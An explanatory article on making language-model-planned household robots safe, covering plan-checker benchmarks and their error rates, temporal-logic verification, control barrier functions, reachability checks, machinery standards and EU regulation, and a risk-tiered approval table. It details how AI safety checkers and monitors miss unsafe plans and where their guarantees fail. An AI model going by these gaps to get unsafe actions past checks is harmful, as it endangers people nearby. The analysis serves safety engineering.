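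An earlier panel of models had found these 1,044 tasks difficult, so these rates probably overstate the danger in everyday errands. The test was easy in other ways. The models received the relevant facts as text, whereas a robot would first have to see the child. The descriptions also contained few irrelevant actions. When the researchers added more to 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini still planned almost perfectly, but its safety score fell by 22.9 percentage points.

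A separate checker has an easier task than a planner because it only has to judge an existing plan. *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,992 plans, half of them unsafe. Each plan came with an image of the scene and the user's instruction. In one example, the plan turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove. Each step looks harmless in the starting image, but together they could start a fire.

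The published scores are accuracy and F1. Because half the plans were unsafe, these two numbers are enough to calculate each checker's error rates.

| Checker | Unsafe plans accepted | Safe plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 27% |
| Llama Guard 4, a filter for harmful content | 81% | 5% |
| EMBGuard-2B, judging one step at a time | 13% | 65% |
| PlanGuard-2B, trained on whole plans | 13% | 13% |

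GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were both about 80% accurate, but GPT-5.5 accepted more than twice as many unsafe plans. PlanGuard-2B, a small model that could run on a robot, was 87% accurate. Some of its lead may come from training on plans produced by the same process as the test plans, and all the images were synthetic.

Dangers that arise only from a combination of steps were much harder to detect. Chen, Miao and colleagues made 50 pairs of plans in which every step looked safe alone, but one plan in each pair was dangerous as a whole. When checking one step at a time, PlanGuard-2B caught 30 of the 50 dangerous plans and rejected 24 of the safe ones. When checking whole plans, it caught 44 but rejected 27 safe ones, for an accuracy of 67%. It may have been responding more to the presence of a burner than to the order of the steps.

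Models also have trouble applying a robot's physical limits to objects in a picture. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models limits such as 10 kg per arm and asked them to point to objects the robot could safely lift. Across 164 images, the models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They did far better with written accounts based on hospital injury reports. On those, the three strongest models identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average.

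A robot may also have to find a hazard that nobody has mentioned. In *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025), models explored 1,000 simulated home scenes and reported what looked dangerous. The best model had an F1 score of 34.7%, compared with 98.0% for a person. Models were usually right about the hazards they reported, but they missed most hazards. If such a model reports no hazards in a kitchen, that is weak evidence that the kitchen is safe.

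### Check a plan against written rules

Some dangers are simple enough to write down in advance. Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, check robot programs against rules in temporal logic, the notation for what must happen and when. One rule for an outdoor robot is:

G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity)

G means "always", X means "at the next step", → means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The formula means that whenever the robot observes a pedestrian, its next step must not be a command to drive.

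The check has four stages:

1. A language model writes a program from a fixed set of functions. Some read the scene, such as "pedestrian observed", and others act, such as "stop".
2. Software converts the program into an automaton, a diagram of every state the program can be in and every route between states.
3. It combines the automaton with every possible sequence of true and false sensor readings.
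4. A model checker, a program that examines all the resulting routes, looks for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns that route as a counterexample.

In one test, the language model wrote two programs for turning right at a junction. The first stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without checking again, so it would have driven at a second pedestrian arriving just behind the first. The model checker found this case, which a few test drives could easily have missed, and passed the second program.

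The proof covers every sequence of readings, but it doesn't establish that the readings are right. For the second program, it proves that the robot never drives immediately after the function "pedestrian observed" returns true. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the function returns false, and the robot can drive at the person without breaking the rule. The proof is also in terms of steps rather than seconds, so if one driving command lasts three seconds, it doesn't cover a pedestrian who appears after the first second.

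The rules can be wrong too, and a model checker would enforce them as written. Another of Yang and colleagues' rules, as printed, forbids the robot to stop when there is a stop sign and no pedestrian or car. They presumably meant to forbid stopping when there was no stop sign, pedestrian or car, but an extra "not" reversed the condition for the sign.

Letting a language model write the rules adds another source of error. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) tested RoboGuard, a system in which a language model turns general safety principles into temporal logic rules for the current scene. Every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard did so because the model had written an incorrect rule.

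Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that programs which pass separately can run one after another without a new check, as long as the step from one to the next breaks no rule. The proof works for rules like theirs, which compare one moment with the next, but not for rules that depend on what happened earlier. For example, one such rule is "never put napkins beside the stove once the burner is on". One program turns on the burner, and a second looks at the stove and then puts down the napkins. Each program satisfies the rule alone, and the step between them breaks nothing because the second program begins by looking. But when they run in sequence, the robot breaks the rule one step later by putting down the napkins. For rules of this kind, the engineer has to check the combined program.

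### Limit the robot whatever the plan says

All these checks can accept a dangerous plan, so the robot also needs limits that apply whatever commands it receives. These limits work between the planner and the motors, and the language model cannot change them.

The simplest limits are caps on speed and force. A force cap protects people only if it suits the tool. A 1 cm² gripper pad pushing with 50 newtons puts 50 newtons per cm² on the skin. With the same force, 2 cm of a blade edge 0.1 mm wide puts 2,500 newtons per cm² on it, so a cap that makes a bare gripper safe gives little protection from a knife.

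A protective stop halts the robot when a sensor detects a person too close. How close depends on how far the robot and the person travel before the robot is still:

distance needed = v × t + v² ÷ (2a) + w × (t + v ÷ a)

Here v is the robot's speed, w is the person's, t is the time between detection and braking, and a is the braking deceleration. If the robot's hand moves at 1 metre per second, a person approaches at 1.6, and the hand brakes at 5 metres per second squared, a sensor that triggers the brakes in 0.1 seconds requires a distance of 0.68 metres. The fast VLM that Li, Song and colleagues used as a monitor took 0.28 seconds per answer, which raises the distance to 1.15 metres. GPT-6 Astra took 8.7 seconds in the same tests and would require 23 metres.

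#### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function slows the robot as it approaches a limit, instead of waiting until it gets there. The engineer defines a quantity h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A filter then allows only commands that satisfy:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining room. If the planner's command satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest command that does.

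Suppose the hand must stay 20 cm from a person, so h is the distance minus 20 cm, and α is 2 per second. At a distance of 70 cm, the hand may approach at up to 100 cm per second. At 30 cm, the limit is 20 cm per second, and at 20 cm it is zero. If the person is moving towards the hand at 50 cm per second, the filter makes the hand back away at 30 cm per second when they are 30 cm apart.

Measurement errors directly affect this limit. If the camera places the person 10 cm too far away, the filter allows 40 cm per second when it should allow 20. The guarantee also assumes that the motors can follow the corrected command and that a safe command exists. There may be no safe command when the robot is between a person and a wall.

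#### Reachability checks

A reachability check makes sure that the robot can always stop without hitting an obstacle. Before each short movement, software calculates all the space the arm could occupy during that movement and the braking that follows, allowing for errors in how the motors follow commands. The robot may start only if this space contains no obstacle. While it moves, the software looks for the next safe movement. If the software doesn't find one in time, the robot uses the braking manoeuvre that the software has already checked.

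Wan and colleagues contrast reachability checks with invariance certificates. An invariance certificate proves once that a controller keeps the robot inside a safe region on every possible path, while a reachability check has to run again for each new movement. A reachability check can show that the arm will stop before it reaches an obstacle, but it can't prevent a person from walking into the arm after it stops.

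#### What each layer assumes

| Layer | What has to be true | Harm it can still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and force limits | The limits suit the tool and the part of the body it could touch | A slow cut from a knife |
| Protective stop | The sensor detects the person in time, and stopping is safe | A burn from a hot pan in a stationary gripper |
| Control barrier function | Distances and the model of the robot's movement are accurate, and a safe command exists | Any harm that is not part of h |
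| Reachability check | Motor errors and obstacle movements stay within their assumed bounds | A person walking into the stopped arm |
| VLM's verdict | The model recognises this hazard in this image | Any hazard it misses |

An engineer can test the assumptions behind the first four rows one at a time, for example by measuring braking distance or camera error. The VLM's row has no such list of assumptions, so the only evidence is how often the model was right on other cases, which may not resemble the next one. Kim and colleagues also distinguish formal guarantees from statistical or empirical evidence. They find that formal methods offer little support for long tasks with a lot of contact, which describes most kitchen work.

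The two approaches can work together. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) uses a language model to suggest common-sense restrictions that are "invisible" in a 3D map, and control barrier functions to enforce them. For example, a map shows a laptop as a low, flat obstacle, and the language model can add that a full cup shouldn't pass above it. The control barrier functions then guarantee mathematically that the cup stays out of that space, but only if the language model has suggested the restriction.

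### What standards and law require

In machinery standards, a safety function is one whose failure would immediately increase the risk of harm. One example is a stop that keeps a robot arm from hitting a person. ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots, and its 2025 edition has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. For their tests, Jindal and colleagues drew on it and on ISO/TS 15066, which gives guidance on limiting power and force when robots work beside people. Household robots fall under a different standard, ISO 13482.

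A safety function must also be reliable. ISO 13849-1 grades the control systems behind such functions, and a common grade for robots, performance level d, requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would have to run the system for 3 million hours, or about 340 years, without a dangerous failure. Instead, they use components with known failure rates, duplicate the important circuits, and design the system to stop the robot when it detects a fault. These methods are hard to apply to a VLM, because two copies of one model would make the same mistake and a model that fails to detect a person produces no fault signal.

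The European Union's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, according to *Webinar*, an event page from the Swedish research institute RISE. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* explains that an independent body must assess safety components that change their own behaviour through machine learning, so manufacturers can't certify these components themselves.

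*Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German workplace-safety commission KAN, reports that an EU law published on 24 July 2026 amended the AI Act so that only the Machinery Regulation sets requirements for high-risk AI in machines. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, this should spare manufacturers a second assessment under the AI Act. The European Commission still has to write the AI-specific requirements, and Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the expected date.

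That leaves about 18 months in which the Machinery Regulation applies without them. Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to this gap in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They describe a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The brake never engages, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers can follow technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

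### Could a VLM checker be a safety function?

Whether a VLM performs a safety function depends on how the robot uses its output. A VLM that checks whether the mug reached the shelf performs quality control. If the arm may move at full speed only when a VLM detects nobody nearby, that VLM performs a safety function, whatever its developer calls it. The revised AI Act makes a similar distinction. According to Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement*, the Act's definition of a safety component excludes AI that only assists users, optimises performance, automates work or manages quality.

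A VLM that keeps learning on the robot would clearly count as self-evolving. One with fixed weights might not, because it doesn't change while it runs, though its developer may replace it with a new version every few months. Each new version would need its own tests, because the old error rates may no longer apply.

On current evidence, a VLM shouldn't be the only thing protecting a person. The VLMs in the PlanGuard test accepted at least one in eight unsafe plans, and general-purpose models can take seconds to answer. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's latest reasoning model for robots stops a humanoid when someone comes near and restarts it only when the area is clear. But the model is off by an average of 0.96 seconds when asked to find the moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI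 and robotics* describes an earlier version's ability to stop for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

A VLM is worth adding as an extra layer because it can catch most plans that would cause harm the physical limits don't cover, such as melting plastic. It works best if it can only make the robot more cautious. It may reject a plan, slow the arm or call a person, but it may not raise a speed limit or cancel a stop. The other limits then still apply if the VLM wrongly judges a plan safe, and wrongly judging one unsafe only causes a delay.

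This advantage disappears if people relax the other protections because the VLM is there. For example, an engineer who shortens the stopping distance because the VLM checks for people has made the VLM a safety function.

### Match the evidence to the harm

The evidence required before a robot carries out a plan should depend on the harm the plan could cause. If 3% of accepted plans are wrong, that may be tolerable for a robot moving sponges but not for one carrying knives past people.

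Software agents already use decisions of this kind. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a guard model that allows an agent's action, refuses it or refers it to a person. It refers the action when a safety-critical detail is missing, when it is unclear who authorised the action, or when the effect would be large and irreversible. For robots, Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that tests whether a model triggers protective stops, refuses tasks that break operating limits, holds back infeasible tasks and asks for help when an instruction is ambiguous.

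The table below shows one way to apply this in a kitchen. In every row, the speed, force and stopping limits are active, and the plan has already passed the checks for feasibility and for the user's goal.

| Worst likely result if the checks are wrong | Can someone undo it? | Example | Further evidence needed before moving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost time or a mess | Yes, easily | Move a sponge with nobody in reach | None | Automatic pass |
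| A broken or spoiled object | Partly | Carry a full mug across the room | A hazard check of the whole plan, and a grip reading from a sensor the planner didn't use | Second check |
| Costly damage or a minor injury | With difficulty | Put a pan on a burner, or throw away papers | A person sees the plan, the objects and the reason for asking, and agrees | Human approval |
| Serious injury or fire | No | Carry a knife past someone, or heat a plastic bowl | No verdict or approval is enough while the hazard remains | Refusal |

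A plan belongs in the row that fits its most dangerous step or combination of steps. A plan with nine harmless steps that ends with napkins beside a lit burner belongs in the last row. If the robot can't tell which row applies, perhaps because it can't identify the liquid in a bottle, it should use the stricter one. A person's approval covers one plan in one scene, so it lapses if someone new walks in.

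If a robot asks for approval too often, people may start approving plans without reading them, which makes the third row less effective. Suppose a robot does 50 safe tasks a day and sends every plan that its VLM flags to a person. At Claude Opus 4.6's false rejection rate in the PlanGuard test, that person would get about 13 needless requests a day. Running the hazard check only on plans outside the first row would reduce the number.

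A robot that refuses a plan may still be able to do the task safely. In DESPITE, a typical task takes about five actions, and the safe plan is usually one action longer than the dangerous one. The robot can pour the soup into a metal pan, which moves the task up to the third row. For the knife task, it can wait until the person has left the kitchen.
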